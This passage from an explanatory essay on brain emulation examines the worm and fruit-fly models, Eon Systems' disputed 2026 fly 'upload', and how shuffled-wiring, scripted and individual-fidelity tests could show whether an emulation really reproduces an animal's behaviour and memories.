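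The list is still far from a model, because a builder would also need to know when each neuron releases its peptides, how far they spread, and what they do to the cells they reach. In September 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues wrote that no simulation of the worm included neuropeptides. OpenWorm seems to be planning to include them. Its *Master Reference List*, which indexes the sources for its design documents, contains a map with a peptide layer and names Randi and colleagues' recordings as the main data for one tier of validation.

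### What the worm can and cannot test

A worm's behavior is varied enough to test an emulation seriously. It crawls, reverses and pauses. After losing its food, it searches nearby with sharp turns and then ranges more widely. It follows gradients to salt and to the temperature it prefers. It also learns to approach smells associated with food and avoid those associated with harm. In one experiment, worms kept a learned response to a smell after being frozen and thawed.

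A model can crawl convincingly even if its mechanisms differ from the worm's, so better tests change the circumstances. A tester could take a model that crawls towards salt, remove the food, and see whether it starts searching as a real worm would, without further tuning. Learning is harder to imitate, because the model would have to change its own synapses in response to experience and behave differently as a result.

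An even more direct test is to stimulate each neuron in the model and compare the responses with those of real worms. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) did this for a small group of neurons that help the worm choose between crawling forwards and backwards, using Randi and colleagues' measurements for comparison.

The mutant worms could provide a held-out test. The builder would tune the model only to ordinary worms. The tester would then disable the release of dense-core vesicles in the model and check whether it lost the same connections as the mutants. This test couldn't be run on a model without peptides. The recordings are already public, so the tester would need new ones from a different mutant to be sure the builder had not used them.

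The worm is much less useful for testing whether an emulation reproduces a particular individual. Worms differ in their wiring, but nobody has shown that an observer could reliably tell one worm from another by its habits.

The worm also cannot show whether a method would work on a cortex. In a mouse's cortex, thousands of similar neurons share a task, so a method may tolerate errors in many of them if the errors average out. The worm typically has only two neurons of each type, one on each side of the body, so one bad error could disable a behaviour. A method could therefore fail on the worm and still work on a mouse. A method that works on the worm might rely on measuring every neuron separately, which no one could do in a mouse.

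### Why there is still no emulation

One explanation for the delay is that a wiring diagram is not enough, and Randi and colleagues' results strongly support this, at least for the worm. Peptides may matter less for fast signalling in larger animals. Randi and colleagues suggest that diffusion suits the worm's small body, and that distance might make peptide signals slower or weaker in a mammal's brain.

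The other explanation is that few people have tried, and they lacked the right tools. In 2018 OpenWorm had more than 90 contributors in 16 countries but no central funding, and only 43 people used its online workspace in a typical week. For most of the four decades since the map, nobody could have collected the data that an emulation needs. Researchers first controlled worm neurons with light in 2005. *Novel Technological Advances in Functional Connectomics in C. elegans* (2019) reports that the first whole-brain recordings covered about 100 neurons in immobilised animals. A colour-coding system that lets researchers identify almost every neuron arrived in 2021, and the worms that Randi and colleagues used followed in 2023.

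The two explanations are compatible. The new tools matter because the wiring leaves so much out. If the wiring had been enough, OpenWorm's volunteers might well have succeeded years ago without them. A well-funded project might now be able to measure what is missing, or it might find that the worm's behaviour depends on still finer details.

The evidence is too weak to justify pessimism. Fitting the connection strengths did not make the wiring-based model work, but that model was simple and left out peptides. The amount of work isn't prohibitive either. In one recent study, researchers recorded each worm for 16 minutes. At that rate, recording 8,400 worms would take about 2,240 hours at the microscope, which a few laboratories could manage in a year. That many recordings might still not be enough, since passive recording often can't show which neuron caused another to fire.

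In 2023 a group of researchers proposed a more suitable project, a stimulation map of the worm's whole nervous system. They expected it to take thousands of hours of experiments but have not published a budget. Boyden and Körding later called for a similar map. If a model built this way, with peptides included, still gave the wrong responses to stimulation that wasn't used to build it, we should doubt that current methods capture enough detail for any animal. We can learn much less from the failures of underfunded projects that lack most of the necessary data.

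## The virtual fruit fly of March 2026 and the test of behavioural repertoire

On 8 March 2026 Michael Andregg, the chief executive of Eon Systems, announced that his company had uploaded a fruit fly. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) called it "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy". In the company's video, a virtual fly walks towards slices of banana, stops to clean dust off itself, walks on and starts to eat. If the claim were right, brain emulation would already have passed its first test on an insect. Whether it is right depends on how much of the behaviour came from the fly's wiring.

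### The brain model

Eon took its brain model from *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024), whose first author, Philip Shiu, now works at the company. Shiu and his colleagues started from the wiring diagram of an adult fly's brain and replaced each neuron with the same simple unit. They modelled 127,400 neurons, although Eon gives the figure as about 140,000.

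The unit is called a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Its voltage *v* rests at −52 millivolts and follows the equation *T dv/dt = −52 − v + g*, where *T* is 20 milliseconds and *g* is the input from other neurons, which fades with a time constant of 5 milliseconds. When *v* reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires, returns to rest and does not respond to input for 2.2 milliseconds. Each spike raises or lowers *g* in the receiving neuron in proportion to the number of synapses between the two. The direction depends on the sender's neurotransmitter, which software infers from the microscope images.

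Shiu and colleagues took all the constants from earlier research except the strength of a single synapse, which they set at 0.275 millivolts. With these values, about 160 excitatory synapses would have to act at once to make a resting neuron fire.

Every neuron in the model is silent until something stimulates it, so the researchers switched on a group of sensory neurons and watched which others fired. Sugar-sensing neurons activated MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's proboscis, or feeding tube. MN9 fired in every run with the real connection strengths, but in only 1 of 100 runs after the researchers shuffled them.

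The model also predicted results that were not yet known. Earlier work suggested that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracts flies to low concentrations of salt. The model predicted instead that these neurons would suppress feeding, and when the team switched them on with light, flies extended the proboscis less often to a weak sugar solution. In the circuit for cleaning the antennae, two groups of touch neurons connect to the same target, and the model correctly predicted that only one group would activate it strongly.

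### What the 91 per cent measured

Shiu and colleagues compared 164 of the model's predictions with experimental results, and 91 per cent matched. A typical prediction was that a certain neuron would respond to water, or that silencing it would make flies less likely to extend the proboscis.

About two thirds of the predictions came from a single screen, in which the team switched on 106 types of neuron one at a time and watched for movement of the proboscis. The model predicted movement for 11 types, and 10 of them produced it. It predicted no movement for the other 95, but 4 of them produced it. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 per cent, which probably explains the other figure in circulation. The entertainment site We Got This Covered, for example, reported that the model could predict "motor movement with 95% accuracy".

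A high score on the screen is easy to get, because only 14 of the 106 types moved the proboscis. A model that always predicted no movement would have scored 87 per cent. Shiu and colleagues put the model's accuracy at 84 per cent when they left the screen out. That is still impressive for a model with one adjustable number, but it doesn't measure the virtual fly's behaviour, because the model had no body at the time and the experiments covered only feeding and antennal grooming.

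Several of the errors arise because the model leaves out features of real neurons. Activating a type of neuron called Phantom makes real flies extend the proboscis, probably because Phantom inhibits another neuron that would otherwise suppress the feeding circuit. In the model, every neuron starts out silent, so that other neuron isn't suppressing the circuit and inhibiting it has no effect. Another type, Usnea, seems to signal with peptides, which the model also omits.

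### From the brain to the body

Eon used NeuroMechFly, a simulated fly body with 87 joints that other researchers had built from an X-ray scan of a fly. A physics engine calculates the forces on the body and its contact with the ground. Eon Systems explains that the brain and body simulations run alternately in a loop.

1. A program turns events in the virtual world into activity in chosen sensory neurons. Sugar activates taste neurons on the legs and proboscis, and virtual dust activates touch neurons on the antennae.
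2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds.
3. The program reads a few output neurons. Most are descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. One sets forward speed, two types set the direction of turning, and others trigger grooming. MN9 triggers feeding.
4. The body moves for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses, and the loop starts again.

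A fly has more than a thousand descending neurons. Eon manually chose a handful of them and set how strongly each should affect the body. The company concedes that 15 milliseconds may be too slow for some behaviours.

The brain model sends a command such as "forwards" to a controller, which moves the legs. The controller comes with NeuroMechFly and has already learned to imitate walking flies. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the first version of NeuroMechFly concentrated on walking and grooming, two of the behaviours in the video.

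Eon compares its descending neurons to a steering wheel and accelerator, from which you can tell a lot about where a car will go without a model of the engine. The comparison has some biological basis. The Transmitter's *Long-sought walking circuit found in fruit flies* reports two studies that locate the walking rhythm in the nerve cord, which is why even headless flies can walk. A living fly's brain also leaves the stepping to something else, but the nerve cord is part of the fly's nervous system, so an emulation of the fly would have to include it.

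Vision contributed even less. The visual activity came from a separate model of the fly's motion-sensing pathway, which other researchers had trained on a visual task. Eon fed this activity into the brain model but called it "somewhat decorative", because it barely affected what the virtual fly did. An approaching object activated escape neurons in the brain model, but Eon had not yet connected them to an escape movement.

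Eon itself lists many features missing from its virtual fly. The neurons have no branches and no variety of ion channels. The fly has almost no plasticity, learning, hormones or internal states such as hunger and arousal, and Andregg says it cannot form long-term memories. Two days after his announcement, the company wrote that the work did not yet prove that structure alone could produce a fly's whole behavioural repertoire.

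### Objections to the word "uploaded"

Some of the sharpest criticism came from Eon's own advisers. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026) quotes Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation, who said he had advised the company privately. He said Eon had ignored his most important advice, which was not to claim a fly upload without very good evidence, and he asked for the publication containing that evidence. Hayworth later accused Eon of trying to steal the credit from the scientists who would one day make the claim truthfully. Robin Hanson, another adviser, reposted Hayworth's first comment. Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the roadmap and also advises Eon, was more enthusiastic and expected to learn from both the successes and the failures.

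Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* objects that the body hides the brain model's mistakes. If a controller already handles balance and walking, a noisy or badly timed command still produces a neat step. The foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, argues that a random number generator or another animal's brain could therefore appear to behave like a fly. It calls this a "puppet effect". The surroundings also help hide mistakes, because the video presents one cue at a time and each may have only one sensible response.

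A very short script could produce similar footage. It would make the fly groom if there is dust on its antennae, eat if there is sugar at its mouth, and otherwise walk, turning towards the side where the taste of food is stronger. Each rule would use the same controller as the brain model, so the movements would look the same. With random commands, the fly would still walk and groom convincingly, but at the wrong times, and it would often miss the banana. Someone who ran the program many times could still pick out a good clip.

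Shiu and colleagues had good evidence that the feeding and grooming pathways in Eon's brain model resemble the real ones, but the video adds little to that evidence. Outsiders could not easily test the alternatives in March because, as The Decoder noted, Eon had published the code for the brain model but not for its connection to the body. Neither of the company's two posts reports a run with a script or with shuffled wiring.

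Andregg told The Verge, in reply to the critics, that uploading has different levels and he doesn't see it as all or nothing. The idea is reasonable, since the roadmap also grades success by levels. But Eon's fly, with a handful of behaviours and no learning, falls well short of the roadmap's species-generic level. And if a model counts as a partial upload just because its wiring comes from a real brain, Shiu's model already qualified in 2024, before it had a body. Levels of uploading are informative only if someone defines them and measures which one the fly reaches. Eon said in March that it was drafting a framework for this.

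### Counting what the network does

A better test would begin before anyone builds the model, with a long list of behaviours observed in living flies, including standing, walking backwards, flying, escaping, courting and sleeping. For each behaviour, the tester would compare how often and in what circumstances the model and a group of real flies perform it, allowing for differences between individual flies.

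The tester should also record what the network contributed. A network that drives the leg muscles deserves more credit than one that triggers a walking program, because if both count equally, the score mostly measures the body software.

This kind of scoring became practical once researchers had mapped the nerve cord together with the brain. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* presents the first such map of an adult fly, which was female, and there is now a map of a male. In *The cyborg fly*, Muñoz Arias (2026) turned both maps into networks of about 160,000 neurons, using the same type of model neuron as Shiu and colleagues. Spikes from the motor neurons drove the simulated joints directly. Where the wiring could not produce a behaviour, he added an artificial controller and labelled it. The table gives some of his results.

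| Behaviour | Female wiring | Male wiring |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the proboscis to sugar on the mouthparts | Yes | Yes |
| Extend it to sugar under the feet | No | No |
| Resist a push on a leg joint | Partly | Yes |
| Hold the body up | No | No |
| Walk with six coordinated legs | No | No |
| Signal take-off when an object looms | No | Yes |
| Back away from a touch on one antenna | No | Yes, with an added walking controller |
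| Steer towards an odour 15 mm away | No | No |
| Stay upright in flight | No | No |

A healthy fly can do all nine. Some of the female network's failures may come from gaps in the data, since much of its left visual system lacks labels. The walking failure is harder to explain this way. Both virtual flies tipped over with all six feet on the ground. Muñoz Arias suggests three possible reasons: the number of synapses poorly predicts the strength of a connection, the model lacks neuromodulation and most electrical synapses, and the simulated body may not respond like a real one.

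The sugar result points to the first of these. Taste neurons on the mouthparts reach MN9 in two steps, but those on the legs need three or four, and the signal along those routes is 20 to 500 times weaker. The maps contain all the relevant wiring, and real flies do respond to sugar under their feet, so a model that estimates connection strength from the number of synapses must be getting something wrong.

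### Hunger, arousal and unfamiliar situations

A hungry fly and a full one respond differently to the same drop of sugar, so each behaviour needs testing in more than one internal state. The review *Connectomes* (2026) describes simulations like these as copies of the wiring that run "under assumed dynamics in a single state". Eon's fly would approach food in much the same way however many meals it had already eaten.

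A builder could add an adjustable hunger setting to the model. Shiu and colleagues report that hunger acts mainly on the sugar-sensing neurons and some of the neurons they connect to, so the setting could make those neurons more excitable. To test this, a researcher would starve real flies for several different lengths of time and measure how their feeding, walking and tolerance of bitter food change. The researcher would then adjust the setting until the model's feeding matched the flies', and check whether its walking and tolerance of bitter food matched too. A setting that imitates only hunger's effect on feeding would probably get the other two wrong.

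Arousal can even reverse a result. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, ran the female wiring in the NeuroMechFly body and stimulated one steering neuron at a time. Stimulating the neuron DNa01 turned the fly away from the stimulated side when the rest of the network was silent, but towards that side, as it should, when the smell neurons supplied steady background activity. The steering neurons work partly by reducing activity on one side, and a silent network has no activity to reduce. A tester who tried only one condition could have judged the steering wiring right or wrong, depending on which condition it was.

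The test should also include held-out situations, for which nobody tuned the model. A fly might have dust on its antennae while standing on food, taste sugar and something bitter together, or see a threat approach while it eats. A programmer scripting the fly's behaviour would have to foresee every such combination, whereas an emulation should need no new rules.

Muñoz Arias tried something similar by turning on all the senses of his virtual flies at once. The fly with male wiring signalled take-off in all 20 runs with a looming object, as it should. But it also signalled take-off in 18 of 20 runs with a drum turning around it, which normally makes flies turn with the drum. Testing one sense at a time had not revealed this.

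### Shuffled wiring and scripted brains

As with the worm, even a long list of correct behaviours would not show that the wiring produced them unless scrambling the wiring made the behaviours worse. *A Single-Cell Level and Connectome-Derived Computational Model of the Drosophila Brain* made this kind of comparison in 2019, between an early network of 20,089 fly neurons and a randomised version of it.

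Minnick and colleagues ran the kind of comparison that Eon's posts lack. Their virtual flies searched nine arenas for 32 odour sources, some behind walls. Flies with the real wiring reached 95 per cent of the sources. When the researchers shuffled which neurons connect to which, but kept the number and sign of each neuron's connections, the flies reached 18 per cent. The researchers also replayed a successful fly's leg commands from a slightly different starting direction. Because the commands were fixed, the fly could not respond to what it sensed, and it reached 2 per cent.

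A hand-written rule did the steering, so this result is weaker evidence than it seems that the fly's wiring can navigate. The rule compared the odour on the left and right and slowed the legs on one side. The network supplied only a single number for how attractive the odour was, calculated from the outputs of the mushroom body, a region involved in learning about smells. Minnick and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment does not show that the wiring computes the turn. When they set the number by hand, even flies without a mushroom body found the food again.

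Muñoz Arias rebuilt the experiment from its description. His flies reached 71 per cent of the sources, which was too few to count as a faithful copy by the standard he had set in advance, but shuffling the wiring impaired them just as badly. When he switched off the steering rule and left the network intact, the flies did no better than a random walk. He then kept the rule and fixed the attractiveness at 1. Flies with real wiring reached 23.5 sources on average, those with shuffled wiring 22.9, and those without the outputs and main cells of the mushroom body 24.8.

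Fixing the number amounts to giving the fly a scripted brain, and the scripted fly navigated as well as the others. The shuffled control had not revealed this because shuffling silenced most of the mushroom body and brought the number close to zero. Any damage with the same effect would have stopped the fly from finding food. A tester therefore needs a shuffled control to check whether the behaviour depends on the network at all, and a scripted control to check whether it depends on more than a simple signal. Muñoz Arias worked alone, and an AI coding assistant wrote most of his software, so another team should repeat the experiment. But Minnick and colleagues' own test with the number set by hand supports the same conclusion.

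In Muñoz Arias's networks, MN9 stopped responding to sugar when he shuffled connections across the whole nervous system. It kept responding when he swapped partners only among neurons of the same type, but nearly stopped when he kept the partners and shuffled the connection strengths. Feeding therefore depends on which cell types connect and how strongly, but hardly on which individual cells connect. A feeding test could support a claim that a model emulates a typical fly, but would provide little evidence that it matches a particular one.

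Testers also need enough shuffled networks. With five, the real network has a one-in-three chance of ranking highest or lowest by luck, because each of the six networks is equally likely to rank at either end. Reducing that chance to one in twenty requires 39 shuffled networks.

Researchers also have to choose the right measurement. Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?*, simulated the leg circuits of two male nerve cords and compared them with rewired versions. Rhythm was a poor test, since many of the rewired networks were more rhythmic than the real ones. Alternation between opposing muscles was a good test, because the real networks scored 0.31 and 0.17 on a scale where 1 means perfect alternation, while the best rewired networks scored only 0.14 and 0.08. When the researchers reassigned the inputs of opposing muscles to each other, the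 muscles began to contract together.

If the builder trains any part of the model, the shuffled versions must get the same training, as with Brunton and colleagues' worm-driven fly. This requirement applies, however well the fly walks, to controllers like the one in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026), which uses the brain's wiring as its architecture and learns to move a fly's body.

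These controls require very few resources compared with mapping a brain. Muñoz Arias's whole study, which covered two nervous systems and all the shuffled networks, took about 1,700 processor-hours on a university cluster.

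## Individual flies and mice as tests of fidelity

A fly emulation could walk, groom, feed and court as flies do without matching any individual fly, and for some research that would be good enough. A human emulation that behaved like an average adult would be a major achievement, but it would be no use to the volunteer whose brain was scanned if it lacked that person's memories, tastes and temperament.

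Tests of repertoire cannot detect this failure. Every scan has gaps, and the easiest way to fill a gap is with a value typical of that type of neuron. Each typical value makes the emulation a little less like its source and a little more like the average fly, which could improve its score for species-typical behaviour. Carboncopies Foundation calls an upload without an individual's specific memories or synaptic strengths "a generic model, not an upload".

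A test of individual fidelity should ideally use animals that are genetically identical and raised alike, so that a builder cannot reproduce the differences between them just by knowing the strain. Laboratories can supply such flies and mice.

### Left-turning and right-turning flies

Buchanan, Kain and de Bivort (2015), in *Neuronal control of locomotor handedness in Drosophila*, put each fly alone in a small Y-shaped maze for two hours and recorded which way it turned at the junction. Some flies mostly turned left and others mostly right, even within strains of genetically almost identical flies. Each fly kept its bias for life but did not pass it on to its offspring. Buchanan and colleagues also found that neurons in the central complex, a region involved in steering, control how strong the biases are.

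*Precise Quantification of Behavioral Individuality From 80 Million Decisions Across 183,000 Flies* (2022) pools about a decade of experiments with these mazes. The average fly turned right 49.6 per cent of the time. The standard deviation between flies varied by strain but was typically between 10 and 20 percentage points, so a fly that turns right 70 per cent of the time is not an extreme outlier. The flies made about 435 turns each. If the turns are independent, the standard error of a fly's measured bias is about 2.4 points, which is small compared with the differences between flies.

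The same session also shows how many turns a fly makes and how often it alternates between left and right. Turn bias and number of turns are almost uncorrelated (0.04), so a tester who uses both learns nearly twice as much as from either alone, provided both are stable. A tester can also repeat the session in the dark, where some flies have a different bias. An emulation of such a fly should show the same change.

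Flies also have favourite directions. *Drosophila maintain a consistent navigational goal angle for days to weeks* (2025), a preprint, describes flies walking in a virtual environment with a single visual cue that served as a sun. Individuals often picked a direction relative to the cue and kept to it for tens to hundreds of metres over days to weeks. When the researchers rotated the virtual world, the flies corrected their course, and after 12 hours of darkness they returned to the same heading. A heading can take any value around a circle, so it could distinguish flies well if it proves precise enough. It is also harder to emulate than a turning bias, because the fly may have settled on it as an adult, and the scan would then have to capture whatever the fly's brain stored.

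### How much the wiring explains

If an individual's habits come from features that a scan can record, an emulation has a fair chance of reproducing them. The best evidence that some habits do comes from a 2020 experiment on fly vision. A single fly walks back and forth between two black stripes on opposite sides of an arena, and a trench of water keeps it from reaching them. Some flies keep to a narrow path and others wander widely. When the researchers tested the same flies on three separate days, their path widths correlated at 0.74 to 0.77. Inbred flies varied as much as others, and the offspring of straight walkers walked no straighter than the offspring of wanderers.

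The researchers suspected that differences in the dorsal cluster neurons, which carry visual signals from one side of the brain to the other, made individual flies walk differently. Chance events during development determine where each of these neurons ends, and their number ranged from 22 to 68. In 103 flies, they compared 36 measures of behaviour with 37 features of these neurons. The more unevenly the neurons reached the left and right medulla, an area that processes visual motion, the straighter the fly walked. This asymmetry had a correlation of −0.67 with the width of the fly's path, so it accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in path width. Roughly a quarter of that variation is not stable from day to day, so if these flies were as consistent as the ones tested repeatedly, the asymmetry accounts for about 60 per cent of the stable part.

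Picking the strongest of 1,332 possible correlations tends to exaggerate its size, but with 103 flies a correlation this strong would almost never arise by chance. When the researchers silenced the neurons, the correlation disappeared. They also took 20 flies with wide paths and deprived each of sight in one eye to create an artificial asymmetry, and the flies walked straighter. Flies chosen for extreme scores usually score closer to average when retested, but the researchers saw the same change across all 79 flies they had tested, which selection cannot explain.

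Odour preference is harder to trace. Churgin, Lavrentovich and colleagues (2025), in *A neural correlate of individual odor preference in Drosophila*, put genetically identical flies in narrow tunnels with a different unpleasant smell at each end and tracked each fly's position for three minutes. They then recorded how neurons in the same flies responded to a panel of odours. The activity of receptor neurons, which bring signals in from the antennae, did not predict preference. The activity of projection neurons, which relay those signals deeper into the brain, explained 20 per cent of the variation in preference among 69 flies. The preference therefore seems to arise partly at the synapses between these two types of neuron.

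To look for a structural cause, Churgin and colleagues measured the density of Bruchpilot, a protein at the sites where the receptor neurons release their transmitter. Its density explained only 9 per cent of the variation in 53 flies, and among the 31 flies they had not used to fit the model, the relationship could have been due to chance. After correcting for noise in the measurements, they estimate that projection-neuron activity would explain 46 per cent of the variation (90 per cent interval 6 to 90) and Bruchpilot density 15 per cent (0 to 74).

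The team then varied the synapses in a computer model of 3,062 neurons built from one fly's connectome. When they changed the density of inputs to the projection neurons, the simulated brains differed from one another in much the same pattern as real ones do, but less widely. So small differences at these synapses could produce the individuality, but something else probably contributes.

Churgin and colleagues also list earlier work that links wiring to individual habits. A left-right imbalance in the density of release sites on certain central-complex neurons predicts a fly's turning bias, and the number of synapses between two types of neuron correlates with how much a male sings during courtship. If most individual habits are like these, a good connectome would contain much of what distinguishes one fly from another. But an emulation with accurate wiring could still miss those differences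 if most habits are more like odour preference.

### Mice that grow apart

In 2013 Freund and colleagues put 40 inbred female mice, four weeks old, into one large enclosure with several levels, nest boxes and connecting tubes. Each mouse carried a radio tag, and 20 antennas tracked its movements for three months. The researchers calculated each mouse's roaming entropy, a measure of how evenly it spread its time across the enclosure, and kept a running total over four 24-day periods. According to Science in the Classroom's *New neurons stand out from the crowd*, an annotated version of the paper, the variance between mice in this total grew 22-fold.

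That figure overstates how much the mice diverged. The scores were running totals, so their variance would have grown 16-fold even if every mouse had repeated its first score in each later period. Better evidence of divergence is that a mouse's score in the first period did not reliably predict how fast its total would grow afterwards, so most of the difference at the end had developed in the enclosure. *Individual behavioral trajectories shape whole-brain connectivity in mice* reports a later experiment that scored 38 mice separately in each three-week block, and the differences between them still increased. Some mice kept roaming widely for 12 weeks, while others gradually settled down. *Social interactions impact on the dopaminergic system and drive individuality*, from another group, also found that genetically identical mice diverged in a large shared enclosure and then behaved consistently.

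Mice that roamed more widely in the 2013 experiment had more new neurons in the hippocampus, a region important for memory and navigation. The correlation was 0.46, so roaming and new neurons shared about a fifth of their variation. But roaming might stimulate the growth of neurons, new neurons might encourage roaming, or something else might cause both. The review *What Is Adult Hippocampal Neurogenesis Good for?* still treats the question of cause as open. These mouse experiments included no test comparable to the one in flies, where silencing the suspected neurons made the correlation disappear.

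Mice need time to become individuals, so those scanned soon after weaning might differ too little to tell apart. Roaming is also hard to measure in an emulation, because a mouse's movements depend on its companions, and the emulation would need a virtual enclosure full of convincing mice. Testers could avoid this by recording each mouse exploring an unfamiliar enclosure alone before the scan, then putting its emulation in a virtual copy of that enclosure.

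### Recording the animal before the scan

Because the scan destroys the brain, testers have to measure an animal's habits before it dies. Zanichelli and colleagues call datasets that combine structure and function from the same individual "exceptionally rare", and most of those record neural activity rather than habits.

No team that has mapped an entire adult fly brain appears to have published the habits of the fly it scanned. Eon's virtual fly therefore cannot be tested for individual fidelity. Its brain model comes from a particular female, but nobody knows which way she preferred to turn, and it is too late to find out. The Harvard team's larval zebrafish comes closest to allowing such a test, but one recording session reveals little about a larva's lasting habits.

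Existing maps show that fly brains differ. When researchers compared a map of one female's brain with an earlier, partial map of another's, they found a counterpart for nearly every neuron. Strong connections usually appeared in both brains, but many weak ones appeared in only one. Some cell types, such as the dorsal cluster neurons, also vary in number. It is hard to tell how much of the difference between two maps is individual, because missed synapses and proofreading mistakes look the same as real variation. Comparing a female's map with a male's adds sex differences. Muñoz Arias's male and female networks reacted differently to a looming object, but with only one map of each sex, nobody can say whether this reflects sex, individuality or an error in the data.

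A fly's habits can also change between the recording and the scan. *Drift in individual behavioral phenotype as a strategy for unpredictable worlds* describes 252 flies that researchers tracked in circular arenas for up to 30 days. Each fly's preference for circling one way fluctuated over hours and days around its long-term average. This is consistent with the finding that turning bias lasts for life, since a fly that turns left more often overall can still favor right turns for a week. Testers should therefore record each fly over many days to learn its average bias and how much it varies. They should continue until shortly before the scan, because the emulation will start from the fly's last state, which may not be typical of it.

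### Matching emulations to their sources

Suppose testers record the habits of 20 flies of the same strain, sex and age, and choose 10 at random for scanning. The builder receives the 10 brains but not the behavioural records. When the emulations are ready, someone who does not know which fly each one came from compares its habits with the 20 records and picks the closest match. The records of the 10 unscanned flies serve as decoys.

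A guess has a one in 20 chance of being right, so the probability of exactly *k* correct matches out of 10 is *C(10, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(10−k)*, where *C(10, k)* is the number of ways to choose *k* emulations from 10. The chance of getting at least one match right by luck is 40 per cent. The chance of two or more is about 9 per cent, and of three or more only about 1.2 per cent, so three is a reasonable pass mark. These figures assume that the judge may pick the same fly more than once; otherwise, the chance of three or more rises to 1.3 per cent.

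Three matches would show that some individual differences survived the whole process, but not necessarily many, since the other seven emulations could still be wrong.

The test needs two controls. In the first, the builder swaps connections among neurons of the same type, as Muñoz Arias did. The altered emulations should still behave like flies, but the judge should no longer be able to match them. If the judge still can, the matches must depend on something other than the detailed wiring. In the second, the builder exchanges the left and right sides of the brain model. A left-turning fly's emulation should then turn right. If it doesn't, the bias probably comes from the virtual body or the software.

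A good emulation could also fail the test because of its body. A real fly might turn left because one of its legs is weaker, and its emulation would lose that habit in a standard, symmetrical body. The best habits to test are therefore those that researchers have already traced to the brain, such as how straight a fly walks between stripes.

Ten emulations also require ten brain maps, and proofreading them would take about 330 person-years at the rate achieved for the first complete map of a female fly brain. A smaller pilot would map only the relevant visual circuits of ten flies, and the builder would use these maps to predict how straight each fly had walked.

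### The animal's agreement with itself

Even a perfect emulation would not match its source's scores exactly. If the scores of a group of flies on two days correlate at 0.75, exact duplicates of those flies would also correlate with the originals at only about 0.75. Testers should judge an emulation against this figure, the retest reliability, because it is the highest correlation they can expect. If emulations and sources correlated at 0.6, the method would have reached 80 per cent of that maximum.

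For some habits, an animal's earlier behaviour only weakly predicts its later behaviour. When Churgin and colleagues retested odour preference after three hours, the first score explained only 12 per cent of the variation in the second, a correlation of about 0.35. A tester who expected a correlation near 1 between an emulation and its animal would therefore reject even a perfect emulation.

Testers can raise the ceiling somewhat by running the emulation many times from the same state, which they can't do with a fly, and averaging the results. This removes chance variation from the emulation's score but not from the fly's. The highest possible correlation is then the square root of the retest reliability, or about 0.59 for odour preference. It will be lower if the fly's preference changed between the recording and the scan. If agreement is well above the ceiling, the most likely explanation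 is that the builder had seen the records.

The ceiling also affects the identification test. Suppose the judge uses only path width, with a reliability of 0.75. If scores follow a bell curve, the judge would match a perfect emulation, run once, to the right fly among 20 only about 13 per cent of the time, because several other flies would have similar scores. With ten perfect emulations, the judge would make at least three correct matches only about one time in seven, so a perfect method would usually fail the test.

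If testers measure only one habit, they would do better to check whether the emulations rank in roughly the same order as their sources. A correlation across the ten pairs gives credit for near misses, which exact matching ignores. At the same 1.2 per cent risk of a pass by luck, a perfect method would pass this test about 60 per cent of the time.

The other remedy is to measure more habits. By the standard measure of information, one habit with a reliability of 0.75 provides about 0.6 bits about which fly it came from, and singling out one fly in 20 takes 4.3 bits. Reliable identification would therefore take at least eight such habits, all independent. Turning bias in light, turning bias in darkness, number of turns, alternation, path width, preferred heading and odour preference make seven, but some of these are probably related, and odour preference is much less reliable. Testers would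 need either to measure a few more habits or to set a pass mark below perfect identification. They should decide which before seeing any emulation, by testing the living flies twice and checking how often the judge can match a fly to its own earlier record.

### Whether such habits are enough

A fly's preference for turning left may depend on a few neurons, whereas a person's patience or sense of humour presumably involves much of the brain. A method could therefore reproduce every habit on the list and still change someone's personality, making them blander or more anxious. *Precise Quantification of Behavioral Individuality From 80 Million Decisions Across 183,000 Flies* calls this kind of variability a component of personality, but biologists use the word for any persistent difference between animals. The way a mouse explores is somewhat closer to what psychologists mean by a trait, though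 it is still one dimension of one animal's behaviour.

Supporters of the test can answer that it is mainly useful for exposing bad methods, since a method that cannot preserve which way a fly prefers to turn should not be trusted to preserve a person's character. This is a good answer if a perfect emulation would be likely to pass the test. Failing the version with one habit and ten flies would mean very little, because six out of seven perfect methods would fail it too. Failing a version with enough reliable habits, all traced to the brain, would be close to decisive evidence that the method does not copy individuals.

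The builder's one serious defence would be that the method is too crude for flies but good enough for people. A fly's turning bias depends on a slight imbalance between the two sides of its brain, so a tiny error in a few synapses might reverse it. Human traits may depend on millions of neurons, and errors in many of them might cancel out. Testers could investigate this by looking inside the failed emulations. If the dorsal cluster neurons have the right asymmetry and the virtual fly still walks the wrong path, the scan was accurate and the fault is in how the model's neurons behave, which is unlikely to be confined to flies. If errors do cancel out in larger brains, the same method should produce emulations that can be matched to individual mice. Until it does, a builder who has failed with flies has no evidence that the method would work better on people.

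## Learned memories as a test

Testers can choose what a fly learns, whereas they have to discover which way it prefers to turn. If they toss a coin to decide which of two smells to train a fly to avoid, the smell it avoids will not depend on its genes or upbringing, so a builder cannot get it right by accurately emulating an average fly. Memories are also among the things that people who hope to survive as software most want to keep.

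An emulation can fail to remember for three reasons. The memory may not have survived the preservation of the brain. It may have survived in a form that the scan doesn't record. Or the scan may have recorded it, but the running emulation can't use it or learn anything new. Most of the evidence so far is about whether memories survive preservation and where in the brain they are stored.

### Whether memories survive preservation

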